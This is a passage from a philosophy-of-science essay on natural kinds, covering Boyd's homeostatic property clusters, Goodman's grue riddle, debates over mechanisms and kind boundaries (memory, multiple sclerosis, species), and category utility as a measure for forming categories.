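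The increases shrink because the properties are useful only as evidence of which group a thing belongs to. One property makes it 90 per cent likely that the thing belongs to the group where that property is common, and two make it nearly 99 per cent likely. After that, further properties add little evidence about the group. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation within the group, so the learner can never be more than 90 per cent confident that the thing has an unchecked property.

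If the four properties were just as common as in the model but unconnected, seeing one would leave the chance of seeing another at 0.5, and only one thing in eight would have all four or none. In the model, about two in three do. A learner who knew nothing about the groups could find by counting that the properties cluster.

About one in twenty things has exactly two of the four properties. This evidence is evenly balanced, so even a learner who knew all the probabilities could not tell which group they came from. These things resemble the hybrid ducks, except that each does belong to one group or the other, whereas Boyd thought that for some real cases there is nothing further to know.

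*Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* reworks Boyd's theory by describing co-occurrence in terms of information, and we can describe the model in the same way. If a property is as likely to be present as absent, our uncertainty about it is one bit. In the model, finding out that a thing has one property, or that it lacks it, removes about 0.32 bits of uncertainty about each of the others. This suggests an answer to the objection about drakes and hens. No single plumage is common to all mallards, but a green head goes with curled black feathers above the tail, and mottled brown plumage goes with a loud quack. A species can therefore support many predictions even though its members come in several forms.

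All these figures come from frequencies and would be the same whatever had produced the frequencies. Suppose a learner has recorded a thousand things, and then whatever held their properties together stops working. From then on, seeing one property will give the learner no information about the others, but the learner could not have predicted this from the record. To apply the figure of 0.82 to the next thing, the learner has to assume that whatever produced the clusters is still operating. Knowing the mechanism would be a reason to assume so.

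### Recoding one property

We can also use the model to restate Goodman's riddle, in which the same observations fit opposite predictions, as a problem about clusters. We replace the fourth property with a recoded one that depends on a future time t. A thing has the recoded property if someone examines it before t and it has the fourth property, or if no one examines it before t and it lacks the fourth property.

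Two learners examine the same thousand things before t. One records the four original properties, and the other records three of them and the recoded one. Their records and the correlations they find are identical, because the fourth property and the recoded one have occurred together in every case so far. After t, both learners use the correlations to predict whether new things have the original fourth property.

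| Other properties seen in the new thing | Chance of the fourth property, for the learner who did not recode | Chance of the fourth property, for the learner who did |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| two | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| three | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Both learners have found a cluster of four properties and reasoned correctly from the correlations. After t, the more of the cluster they see in a new thing, the more strongly they disagree about its remaining properties.

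Recoding all four properties would not change the learner's predictions. A new thing with the first property would then count as lacking the recoded first property. The learner knows that things lacking one recoded property usually lack the others, so she expects the new thing to lack the other recoded properties. She therefore expects it to have the other original properties, as the ordinary learner does. The predictions match exactly because, in the model, absences cluster as tightly as presences. A learner with a completely strange vocabulary may therefore make all the usual predictions.

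The trouble comes from recoding some properties and not others. There are sixteen ways to choose which of the four to recode, including recoding none. Recoding any set of properties leads to the same predictions as recoding the rest, so the sixteen choices yield eight sets of predictions. All eight fit the record before t equally well. If the groups stay as they are, only one of the eight will be right, and a learner cannot tell which from the correlations.

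### Do mechanisms break the tie?

Boyd's clusters include the mechanisms that produce the correlations, so he has a reply that a statistician working only with the record does not. A mallard has a flat bill because of how its genes direct the growth of its head, and that process is the same whether or not anyone examines the bird. Someone who knows this has good reason to expect flat bills after t.

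Knowing the mechanism also helps us choose predicates for induction where simple rules about vocabulary fail. Mallard drakes lose their green heads in early summer and look much like hens until autumn, so a birdwatcher who has seen drakes only between November and May would be wrong to expect green heads in July. The correct predicate, "green-headed until early summer and brown for some time after", mentions dates and looks a little like grue. A ban on predicates that mention times, in the spirit of Carnap's proposal, might exclude both. But moulting explains why a drake's head colour depends on the time of year, while no known mechanism connects an emerald's colour with the date someone first looks at it.

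The birdwatcher's case differs from the miner's because people have watched drakes through many summers, but nobody has seen an emerald after t. The claim that a mechanism will keep working as it has is a generalisation from past cases, and someone could recode it too. The evidence that traces of chromium make emeralds green is equally evidence that chromium makes them grue. If we explain chromium's effect by the way its electrons absorb light, the same problem arises for the electrons. At each level, the mechanism gives us a reason to expect green emeralds only if we already assume that its parts will keep behaving in the ordinary way, not the recoded one.

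A defender of Boyd might answer that the recoded hypothesis requires the mechanism to change at t, while the ordinary one requires it to stay the same. But whether something has stayed the same depends on the respect in which we compare it. A speaker who started with "grue" would say that chromium stays the same if it goes on making emeralds grue, and that the ordinary hypothesis requires a change.

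Mechanisms still help a learner who already has some reliable expectations. They connect properties, so confidence about some can extend to others. If the world is as we think, mechanisms are why emeralds found after t will be green. But a learner with no assumptions about which properties are genuine could not use mechanisms to work out that green is the property to project.

### Which properties are genuine?

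David Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker each gave an account of genuine properties that would fill this gap if it were right. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis held that for any collection of things, however mixed, there is a property that all and only those things have. A small minority of these properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one of them resemble each other in some respect, and together they are enough to describe everything there is. Lewis expected physics to discover them, and mass and electric charge are likely examples. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones. The definition of green in terms of the physics of light would be long, but the definition of grue would also have to include those of blue and of being examined before t, so green is more natural.

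Lewis's account removes the symmetry between green and grue without mentioning any speaker's vocabulary. It would also settle which machine to use in Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, because the right built-in instructions would be the ones that stand for perfectly natural properties. But a learner has no independent way to find out which properties those are. Lewis did use naturalness to explain thought, arguing that where people's behaviour fits both, we should interpret them as expecting green things and not grue ones. But that is a principle for interpreting thinkers, and it does not explain why thinkers who favour natural properties should make better predictions, or how they would come to favour them.

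Lewis also thought that causes and laws depend on how the perfectly natural properties are distributed through space and time. Anyone who accepts this cannot use mechanisms to pick out the genuine properties, because which mechanisms exist depends on which properties are genuine. Boyd's theory would then have to assume Lewis's natural properties, and its mechanisms would not help answer Goodman.

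Shoemaker proposed the opposite order in *Causality and Properties* (1980). On his view, a property is what it is because of what it contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. Being knife-shaped, for instance, gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is also the right size and made of something like steel. If we apply this to the riddle, green is a better candidate for a genuine property than grue. All green emeralds affect light in much the same way. A green emerald examined in 2020 and a blue one that nobody examines before t are both grue, but being grue gives them no shared causal power.

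Shoemaker's account of properties suits Boyd much better. Boyd rejected the view, going back to Hume, that causation is just regular patterns in events. In 1988 he cited Shoemaker's paper when he argued that philosophers may use the notion of a cause without reducing it to something else. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog essay, defends Boyd's theory against the charge that its kinds are conventional by assuming that Shoemaker is right about properties, an assumption that Boyd's eleven clauses do not include.

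Critics of Shoemaker's theory have long worried that it is circular. We identify a power by its effects, but an effect consists in something's having a certain property, which we must then identify by its powers. A grue speaker could exploit this by saying that grue things share a single power, the power to send grue light to the eye, where light counts as grue if it comes from something examined before t and is green, or comes from anything else and is blue. To reject this, we have to say that green light and blue light differ in a way that matters. They do, but saying so again relies on a prior judgment about which differences are real.

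The circle is a serious problem for refuting a sceptic but a smaller one for explaining convergence, because causes affect a learner's senses whatever the learner believes. Light from a stone acts on an eye or a camera in the same way whether or not someone examined the stone before t. To respond to grue, a detector would also need a clock and a record of past examinations. So if Shoemaker is roughly right, learners of very different kinds have a reason to start with something more like green than grue. But they may start with different genuine properties. Many birds see ultraviolet patterns that people cannot, and those patterns have causal powers too.

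### Boyd's answer from within science

Boyd thought a reply to Goodman need not convince someone with no prior beliefs. His 1991 paper sets out what it takes for data to support a theory. The theory must be projectible, which for Boyd means plausible given the best-confirmed background theories, and it must correctly predict the data or be able to explain them. The data must also count against its projectible rivals, and the experimenters must have controlled for the sources of error that projectible theories suggest. Scientists therefore have to eliminate only the projectible rivals, not every rival that fits the data. Mineralogists have no reason to take seriously the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, since nothing in optics or chemistry suggests it.

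It follows that the rules of good inductive reasoning depend on facts about the world that could have been different. Boyd denied that we can justify any rule of induction in advance of experience. He accepted that scientific method is reliable only because scientists came to hold theories that were approximately true in the right respects, and that nothing guaranteed they would. In the seventeenth century, chemists began to think of matter as made of tiny particles, or corpuscles. Boyd describes this change as the beginning of rational method in chemistry, not a result of it.

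A grue speaker with recoded optics and chemistry could follow the same method and reach opposite predictions. Boyd's own premises allow for this. He observes that two sets of background theories can agree about everything observable and still lead scientists to find different new theories plausible. Those new theories will generally disagree about what we will observe. Boyd says our methods have worked because our background theories are approximately true. But the recoded theories would have worked equally well up to t, so past success does not favour ours.

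Boyd would see no need for a further argument, and as far as justifying science goes he may be right, since nobody has found a way to justify all of induction at once without using any of it. But step 4 of the convergence argument is a claim about what learners will in fact do, so it requires an explanation of how they come to start with beliefs, or a sense of similarity, that further experience can improve. Boyd recognised a similar need in ethics, where he made his defence of moral realism conditional on our being able to explain how moral reasoning began with roughly true beliefs. For learners in general, the explanation would have to come from facts about them, such as what their senses respond to and how they came to be built as they are. The starting point does not have to be very good. The corpuscular theory was, as Boyd says, quite far from the truth, but chemists still improved on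 it.

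## Do kinds need mechanisms, and do mechanisms fix where kinds end?

In Boyd's theory, a homeostatic mechanism keeps a kind's properties together and helps determine which things belong to the kind. If so, learners who discover the same mechanisms should agree about a kind's boundaries as well as its typical members. Some critics reply that people have to choose where mechanisms begin and end, so mechanisms cannot settle the boundaries of kinds. Others argue that many good categories have no homeostatic mechanism, and that having one is not enough to make a category good.

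### Is memory one kind or several?

Research on mechanisms has sometimes changed scientists' minds about how many kinds there are. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison (known to researchers as H.M.) to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could still learn skills. Over several days he improved at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having tried it before. Remembering facts and events (declarative memory) therefore seems to depend on brain structures that learning a skill (procedural memory) does not require. Carl Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* examines whether it follows from this finding that memory is not a single kind.

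Whether memory is one kind or two depends on which mechanism we examine. Memory for facts and memory for skills involve different parts of the brain, but storing either involves changes in the strength of connections between nerve cells. Both mechanisms are real, but someone who compares brain structures will split memory into two kinds, while someone who compares what happens at the connections may keep it as one.

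Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, turned this difficulty into a general objection to Boyd. He argued that convention enters when we decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He did not claim that kinds are wholly conventional, but he doubted that Boyd's theory could settle scientific disputes about which kinds exist, since both sides may be able to point to a real mechanism. According to *In Response to Craver*, Craver made a similar complaint about Boyd's requirement that a kind have important effects, because importance depends on someone's aims, yet without the requirement there would be far more kinds than any science could want to study.

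Deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type may also lead to a regress, which Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, illustrates with hepatocytes, the cells that make up most of the liver. Hepatocytes are presumably one kind because the same type of mechanism maintains their properties in everyone. We then have to explain what makes the mechanisms in two people's livers the same type. If a further mechanism explains their similarity, we have to ask the same question about that one. If they are alike because they contain the same kinds of parts, we need an account of those kinds. If we count only individual mechanisms, each person's liver cells become a separate kind. The regress would stop if a strict essence distinguished types of mechanism at some level, but Slater cannot think of a clear example, because biological mechanisms vary about as much as whole organisms do.

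The regress is more of a problem for defining kinds than for learning them, since a learner can group liver cells by what they do without a theory of mechanism types. But Craver's other points imply that two learners could know every mechanism in the brain and still disagree about how many kinds of memory there are.

### Where does a disease end?

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether two patients have the same disease. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson defends Boyd's theory for diseases, arguing that if individual diseases are natural kinds, they are homeostatic property clusters. On this view, the process that underlies a disease throughout its course unites its cases.

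In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the insulating sheath around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that destroy more of it. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts nerve signals. This process explains why the disease's other features go together. A plaque on the optic nerve impairs sight, plaques appear as lesions on a brain scan, and drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients.

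This mechanism could begin when T cells bind to myelin or with whatever caused them to bind, and it could end with disrupted signals or with the bladder problems that follow. If different things trigger the process in different patients, counting the trigger as part of the mechanism would split one disease into several.

De Canson replies that philosophers already have several theories of which parts belong to a mechanism, including one from Craver himself. Roughly, Craver's theory is that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part would change the phenomenon being explained, and changing the phenomenon would change the part. But such a theory gives a boundary only after someone has chosen a phenomenon to explain. Two learners who wanted to explain loss of sight in multiple sclerosis would have reason to draw the same boundary, but a third who wanted to explain why the disease starts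 would have reason to draw a different one.

Multiple sclerosis also has subtypes. According to de Canson, people with the relapsing-remitting form repair some of the lost myelin, so their symptoms partly ease between attacks, whereas people with the primary-progressive form do not, and their symptoms never ease. The two forms share one mechanism when it is described in general terms, but have different mechanisms when the description is more detailed.

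By the usual estimate, about 85 of every 100 patients with multiple sclerosis have the relapsing form. A learner who lumps all patients into one category will expect a new patient's symptoms to ease at some point with probability 0.85. A learner who splits them into two categories, and can tell which form the patient has, will be nearly certain either way. Both learners will give the same answer about whether a scan will show lesions. As with the isotopes of hydrogen, translation works only from the finer categories to the coarser one. But splitting leaves fewer patients in each category to generalise from. Among twenty patients, only about three would have the progressive form.

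De Canson accepts that no fact independent of our interests determines whether the two forms of multiple sclerosis are separate diseases, and points out that medical researchers do their work without one. They sometimes contrast multiple sclerosis as a whole with Sjögren's disease, another autoimmune condition, and sometimes contrast the two forms with each other. But multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease could not be grouped as a single disease, because no mechanism underlies just those two conditions. Our interests determine only which of several nested groupings we use.

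This is a good reply to the worry that anything could count as a disease, but the groupings fit inside one another only because de Canson has already chosen which causes count. Smoking can give one person lung cancer and another coronary heart disease. De Canson treats these as different diseases because the underlying processes differ, whatever their history. A health official predicting how a tobacco tax will affect hospital admissions would do better to group smokers' lung cancer and heart disease together and leave out lung cancers in people who never smoked. The official's category also matches a real cause, and it cuts across de Canson's.

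### Kinds without homeostatic mechanisms

Electrons are a natural kind if anything is, but nothing maintains their properties the way a body maintains its temperature. Magnus points out that the electron's mass is a basic parameter in the standard model of particle physics. Boyd also allowed for clusters in which some properties make others more likely, but electrons don't fit that description either, since an electron's mass does not produce its charge.

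Conversely, some homeostatic property clusters are poor candidates for natural kinds. The philosopher Dominic Murphy worried that chartered accountants would qualify, because passing the same exams gives them many shared properties. Magnus allows that someone might accept accountants as a kind, but he thinks we could always construct a cluster too trivial to accept. He concludes that we should separate two questions. The first is what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories. Magnus answers that natural kinds are the categories indispensable to successful science in some domain. The second is what in the world makes a particular category natural. For many kinds, though not all, his answer is a homeostatic property cluster. Magnus thinks this was Boyd's own position, because Boyd described such clusters as only one class of natural kinds.

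Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Boyd's theory does not match scientists' classifications, since it leaves out many kinds that scientists recognise and admits some that they reject. It may leave out some bacterial species, for example, because microbiologists commonly place two strains in the same species if their genomes are about 95 per cent identical, whatever keeps them alike. It may also admit reptiles, because lizards, turtles and crocodiles have scaly skin and mostly rely on outside warmth, and their ancestry and development help to explain why. Many taxonomists reject the group because it excludes birds, the closest living relatives of crocodiles. A defender of Boyd could answer that those taxonomists want categories that record ancestry, and that "reptile" is still useful for predicting which animals will be sluggish on a cold morning.

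Species and their close relatives are supposed to be the theory's best cases, but Slater finds difficulties there too. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are so similar that biologists at first thought the two species were physically identical. If the whole genus *Drosophila* is a natural kind, as seems plausible, interbreeding cannot be what keeps its properties together, because these two species do not interbreed. They resemble each other partly because they share an ancestor. Slater doubts that common ancestry is a homeostatic mechanism, since it does not correct departures from the shared pattern. The pattern may have lasted only because nothing disturbed it.

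One could reply that reproduction is the mechanism, since it copies traits from parents to offspring. Slater finds this unconvincing because the copying is inaccurate enough to supply the variation that evolution depends on. Counting reproduction as the mechanism only when the traits happen to stay the same would make the claim trivial.

Natural selection may also work against a cluster of properties that still supports induction. If birds with small beaks and birds with large beaks both do better than birds with medium ones, selection will tend to make the two groups diverge. The divergence is slow, so an ecologist who studies the birds for a few seasons can still rely on the properties they share.

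Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, who defended Boyd's theory in 2007, can answer in part because they allow a kind's properties to include relations to other things, such as descent from a common ancestor. Brigandt adds in *Typology and Natural Kinds in Evo-Devo* that evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in development affect evolution, offers mechanistic explanations of how body plans arise and change. Shared developmental processes are a better candidate than interbreeding for what unites the fruit flies. But the more types of process we count as mechanisms, the more often we will have several to choose from, which makes Craver's objection harder to answer.

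de Canson takes the stricter course and excludes whatever lacks a mechanism. A low level of iron with no further effects is not a disease, but iron-deficiency anaemia is, because a shortage of iron reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen and so causes breathlessness and fatigue. A broken bone is a state and not a process, so it is an injury and not a disease. This fits the way doctors talk. But "broken wrist" is an excellent category for prediction, since it tells a doctor to expect pain, swelling, a visible line on an X-ray and several weeks of healing. A learner who treated patients would have good reason to form it, whether or not it counts as a disease.

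### Stability, causes or just projectibility?

Knowing that a mechanism exists is not enough to predict that a cluster will last, because we also need to know that the mechanism will keep working. Slater gives the example of a guest room with a thermostat, a clear case of a homeostatic mechanism. If faulty wiring keeps switching the thermostat off, the room's temperature will vary. Slater could build a robot to switch it back on, but then he would need to know that the robot was reliable. He thinks that once we know a cluster will last, we have what induction requires, whatever makes it last.

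He therefore proposes that natural kinds are stable property clusters. Their stability is like that of a clique of friends. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at a shopping mall can expect to find Sarah and Tim there too, but cannot tell from this how long they will all stay. Similarly, some of a cluster's properties must be good evidence for the rest, even if individual things gain and lose the whole cluster.

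The four-property model from the discussion of Boyd shows how strongly observed properties can indicate a cluster. In this example, a thing has the cluster if it has at least three of the four properties. A learner who has seen one property can be 88 per cent confident that the thing has the cluster, and one who has seen two can be 98 per cent confident.

Slater also requires these connections to be robust, meaning that they must still hold under any supposition, or series of suppositions, that is consistent with them, consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the inquiry. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have reported that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, apparently because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene variant for type B. An emergency doctor who relied on this would be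 right to think that it would still hold if the ambulance had arrived sooner or if she had given a different dose. It might have been false if the winter of 10,273 BCE had been slightly warmer, but that does not matter to her patient. The pattern exists because descendants inherited the founders' lack of the variant, and no mechanism restores it when something disturbs it.

Slater holds that each field sets its own standards for how many properties a cluster needs, how reliably some must indicate the others, and which suppositions are relevant. A species that is slowly splitting may therefore be a natural kind for ecology but not for a study covering a million years. He admits that this makes his view less realist than some would like, but adds that certain categories, perhaps including electrons, would remain useful to a field no matter how its aims changed. He takes this idea from the nineteenth-century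 philosopher William Whewell, who thought that a classification is natural when different systems of classification converge on it.

Khalidi's "simple causal theory" does not require a kind to have a mechanism. It treats kinds as "nodes in causal networks", where some of a thing's properties cause many others. Having 79 protons, for example, determines much of how gold behaves, even though it is not a process. Camillo, in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, adopts a minimal view of this type, arguing that it keeps the benefits of stricter theories, such as accurate prediction and the ability to manipulate phenomena, without their problems. The view does account for elements that lack mechanisms. But multiple sclerosis, its subtypes and the wider class of autoimmune diseases all belong to the same causal network, and something still has to determine which of them are nodes.

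Sören Häggqvist went further in 2005. He saw no clear reason why a kind without a mechanism should be any less sound, and held that a category is natural simply because it is projectible. Peter Lipton had made a similar point in 1996, when he asked why we could know more by induction if essences hold properties together than if the properties simply stay together.

The usual argument for requiring mechanisms is that without some underlying reason, past agreement is luck. Christopher Peacocke imagines a roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times running, of which we have watched the first fifty. The generalisation that all hundred spins land on red is true, but if we know the wheel is fair, we have no reason to expect red on the fifty-first spin. Slater can accommodate this example without mechanisms, because a run of luck on a fair wheel is not stable. If the croupier had released the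 ball a moment later, the run would probably have ended. Someone who thinks that naturalness is just projectibility can also deny that the run is projectible, since fifty reds on a fair wheel do not support a prediction. But to explain why they do not, we seem to need either causes or Slater's stability. The same problem arises when we ask why learners would project "green" rather than "grue". If "green" is natural because it is projectible, its naturalness cannot explain why learners would project it.

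### Grouping things by how they develop

Unclear boundaries have led some philosophers, including Brigandt (2022), to propose giving up the concept of natural kind. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, argue instead that some boundaries are unclear only because we look at things at a single moment. A homeorhetic system tends to return to a path of development, as a homeostatic system tends to return to a fixed state.

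Body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, varies smoothly across a population, with no gap between healthy and unhealthy values. But the metabolism of severely obese or severely undernourished people tends to stay as it is, and some people with middling values may already be moving towards one of the extremes, so two people with the same index can be on different paths. Serpico and Guala hold that a new kind begins where such a path branches off, and that its members belong together because they follow the same path, even if they look different along the way.

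Their historical example is the agrarian state. In a theory that Jack Goldstone proposed and Peter Turchin developed mathematically, a growing population at first produces more surplus food, which supports roads, armies and an expanding elite. As the population nears the maximum its land can feed, the surplus shrinks. Some states then collapse, some go through prolonged conflict within the elite, and others delay the crisis by conquering more land. States of similar size and wealth can therefore be heading for different outcomes.

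A smooth spread of cases can hide a sharp boundary. For example, if a quantity x changes at the rate x − x³, it moves towards 1 from any starting value above 0 and towards −1 from any starting value below 0. Two systems that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost indistinguishable, but after six units of time they have reached about 0.97 and −0.97. A learner who measured many such systems only at the start, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, would find no clusters, while one who waited would find two and could work out that the boundary had been at 0.

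Cancer fits this picture in some respects. Khalidi has suggested treating it as a cluster in which a genetic mutation causes the other typical features, such as unchecked growth and spread. But Serpico and Guala report that sequencing has found different molecular subtypes within a single tumour, and that many mutations may be results of cancer rather than causes. Whatever made a population of cells cancerous may no longer be what keeps it that way. A learner who looked for one lasting mechanism could therefore fail to find what the cases have in common.

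Tipping points are harder to identify in real systems than in the equation. Serpico and Guala acknowledge that researchers usually cannot tell exactly when a system reached its tipping point, and often infer only afterwards that it passed one. Some transitions in highly changeable cancer cells appear to be gradual. Scientists' interests also play a role, because scientists care about some branchings and ignore others, and choose how long to watch. Sixty years of data on national debt and growth show no clear threshold between healthy and unhealthy debt, while historians who study centuries see distinct phases. Craver's question about how much detail to include in a mechanism therefore also applies to how much time to include.

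### Central cases and boundaries

These accounts lead us to expect different degrees of agreement between independent learners, even if the learners can observe the same things.

| What makes a category natural | Would learners share central cases? | Would they share boundaries? |
|---|---|---|
| A homeostatic mechanism | Usually | Only if they consult the same mechanisms in the same detail |
| The process underlying a disease | Yes | Outer limits, yes; subdivisions, only if their aims are alike |
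| Being indispensable to a successful science | Yes, if they study the same subject with similar aims | Yes for electrons, often not for species |
| Stability by a field's own standards | Yes, where the clusters are tight | Only if they set similar standards |
| Being a node in a causal network | Yes, where a few properties cause many others | Only where the network has gaps, as between elements |
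| Projectibility alone | Only if they want to predict similar things | Only if they want to predict similar things |
| A shared path of development | Not from a single moment, since members can look unalike | Yes, if they watch for long enough and care about the same branchings |

Agreement on typical cases would therefore do little to show which account is right, because nearly every account allows for it. Agreement on a boundary that runs through a smooth spread of cases would be more informative. It would suggest that the learners had found a real branching point, unless they had similar senses or aims.

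Magnus distinguishes kinds whose members share a single history from kinds whose members can arise independently. Each mallard descends from earlier mallards, while samples of water can form separately on different planets. Under any of these accounts, learners on another planet could therefore arrive at the category of water from their own rivers, but they could not arrive at the category of mallards, however good their methods, until they had encountered life from Earth.

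## How does a learner get from correlated properties to categories?

A learner on another planet might notice that a clear liquid freezes in winter, dissolves salt and puts out fires. To form the category of water, the learner must also treat the next sample as the same sort of thing, so it needs some way of judging which things are more alike than others. This is its similarity measure, which may be innate or chosen. Quine thought natural selection had given people a good one to start with. Psychologists and computer scientists have since written explicit rules for turning lists of properties into categories, which let us check how much of the result comes from the world and how much from the measure.

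### An inherited sense of similarity

Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) starts from Goodman's riddle. Quine proposed that a predicate is projectible if it picks out exactly the members of some kind, so "green" supports predictions because green things form a kind and grue things do not. That shifts the puzzle to the notion of a kind, which depends on similarity. Quine found the scientific standing of both notions dubious, but he thought nothing was more basic to thought. A child learning the word "milk" has to notice that the present situation resembles earlier ones in which she heard the word, and that the present sound resembles the earlier sounds. She cannot have learned all her standards of resemblance this way, because learning from examples already requires one.

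Quine used natural selection to explain why the innate standard works. Creatures whose expectations are badly wrong tend to die before reproducing, so the survivors pass on a sense of similarity that suits the regularities their ancestors met. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how a person's system of kinds changes and multiplies with age, until a standard drawn from scientific theory takes over from the innate one. By that standard, things are alike to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". A child may put whales with sharks because of their shape, while a zoologist puts them with cattle because of their ancestry and anatomy.

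On this account, learners with similar ancestors should agree on categories early on, and learners of any origin should agree later if their sciences arrive at the same theories. But scientists revise their groupings by trying new ones and keeping those that have predicted well, and they need some sense of similarity to generalise from those trials. A learner whose initial sense of similarity is bad enough might never reach the later stage.

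It is also unclear what people inherit. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), suggested that some kinds may be innate, and not only similarity. *Evolving Thoughts* holds that Quine is roughly right, but that we inherit only dispositions to form beliefs and similarity measures, not the beliefs and measures themselves. If people were born with a category of snakes, their agreement about snakes would reflect their shared ancestry. It would tell us little about other learners unless selection would favor the same category in them.

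### Kornblith on small samples

Kornblith's *Inductive Inference and its Natural Ground* (1993) combined Quine's idea with the view that kinds are clusters. According to Sankey, Kornblith asked what the world must be like for us to know it and what we must be like to know the world. He answered that the properties of natural kinds cluster, so we can reliably infer some of them from others. He also argued that evolution has given us concepts whose structure presupposes that there are kinds, and habits of inference that suit such a world.

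This allows Kornblith to defend some habits that look like mistakes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1971 that people confidently judge whole populations from very small samples, and in 1973 that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they remember similar ones. Other psychologists found that people keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless, and overrate their own accuracy. Someone who generalises from two birds of an unfamiliar species may not be making a mistake, though a pollster who generalised from two voters would be.

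Suppose a trait is equally likely to be one that 99 per cent of the birds have or one that 1 per cent have. If a single bird has it, the chance that the next one does is 98 per cent. But if half the birds have the trait, as with being female, seeing it in one bird doesn't change the chance that the next has it. Inferring from small samples therefore works for a learner who picks suitable traits as well as suitable groups. A visitor who saw one mallard drake and expected every mallard to have a green head would have picked a suitable group but the wrong trait. Kornblith devotes a section of his book to how people project the right features of a kind.

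### How far does selection guarantee the fit?

Selection favours categories that help a creature survive, and these need not match the clusters that explain most. Many harmless hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of wasps. Suppose a bird gains one unit from eating a hoverfly and loses twenty from catching a wasp. Even if only one banded insect in twenty can sting, the bird does better to leave them all alone, since per insect caught it would gain 0.95 units on average from hoverflies and lose 1 from wasps. Its best category therefore combines insects that an entomologist puts in different orders. The two can classify insects differently while agreeing on the facts, because their mistakes have different consequences.

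Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, raise a more general version of this worry. They argue that evolution tunes creatures only to the parts of reality that help or hinder them, and that poor reasoning can be highly adaptive. Human colour categories, for example, differ sharply from the physical spectrum of light. A creature whose categories had nothing to do with the causes around it would hardly survive, but this supports only a rough fit between categories and causes in the matters on which survival depended. Those matters did not include telling isotopes apart, which was of no use to our ancestors.

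Selection also cannot have acted on events that have not happened. If t is still in the future, ancestors who looked for green leaves and ancestors who looked for grue ones would have gathered the same food. Selection could have favoured the green-seekers only because a brain that tracked dates of examination would have used more energy. Quine knew that his appeal to Darwin relied on induction, and he accepted the circularity. But the appeal covers only creatures with a suitable evolutionary past. For any other learner, we have to look at how it forms categories.

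### A score for categories

In 1985 the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a measure of how useful a set of categories is. They wanted to explain why people who see a robin usually call it a bird, in preference to the broader "animal" or the narrower "robin". In its averaged form, the measure, known as category utility, gives K categories the score

(1/K) Σ P(C) [Σ P(v|C)² − Σ P(v)²]

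The outer sum runs over the categories C, and P(C) is the share of things in each. The inner sums run over every value v of every property on the learner's list, where the values of a simple property are "present" and "absent". P(v) is the share of all things that have the value v, and P(v|C) is the share of things in category C that have it.

The probabilities are squared because the formula measures how many properties someone would guess correctly. Suppose she guesses whether a thing has each property, saying "present" as often as the property is in fact present. On average, the number she gets right is the sum of the squared probabilities. The part in square brackets is therefore how many more properties she gets right, on average, if she knows the thing's category.

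We can try this on the four-property model, in which a hidden cause gives each property probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, after adding a fifth property that is unrelated to the rest and that half the things in each group have. Someone who knows nothing about a thing guesses 2.5 of its five properties correctly on average. Someone who knows its hidden group gets each of the four clustered properties right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the fifth with probability 0.5, for an average of 3.78. The gain is 1.28, and dividing it by the two categories gives 0.64.

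Grouping things by one of the clustered properties makes that property certain, which is a gain of 0.5. Each of the other three rises from 0.5 to 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. The total gain is about 1.11, and the score is half of that, 0.56. Grouping by the fifth property gains 0.5 for that property and nothing for the others, so it scores 0.25.

Dividing by K stops a learner from improving its score just by adding categories. If we split each hidden group by the fifth property, the total gain rises from 1.28 to 1.78, but dividing by four categories lowers the score to 0.445. One category for each of the 32 possible combinations of properties would allow perfect guessing but score only 0.08.

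A learner that cannot see the hidden groups can come close to them by counting how many of the four clustered properties each thing has. It can put things with at least three in one category and things with at most one in another, and use the first property to sort things with exactly two. This grouping has a category utility of 0.65, slightly more than the true groups, though it misplaces almost 3% of things. Category utility depends only on how well the categories predict the listed properties, so a grouping made from those properties has a small advantage over one based on the cause.

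So far this supports step 4 of the convergence argument. Independent learners who all tried to maximise this score would arrive at nearly the same two categories, and those categories would follow the hidden cause.

### Listing one property three times

Suppose the learner's list includes the fifth property three times, under three names. Grouping by that property makes all three entries certain, so the gain is 1.5 and the score is 0.75. The objects have not changed, and the other groupings score the same as before.

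| Grouping | Fifth property listed once | Fifth property listed three times |
|---|---|---|
| By the hidden cause | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| By the majority of the four clustered properties | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| By one clustered property | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| By the fifth property | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The best grouping now predicts only the property used to make it. Watanabe's ugly duckling argument raised the same problem for counting shared properties, but his count included every possible grouping of the birds. Here, two carelessly chosen entries in an ordinary short list are enough to cause it.

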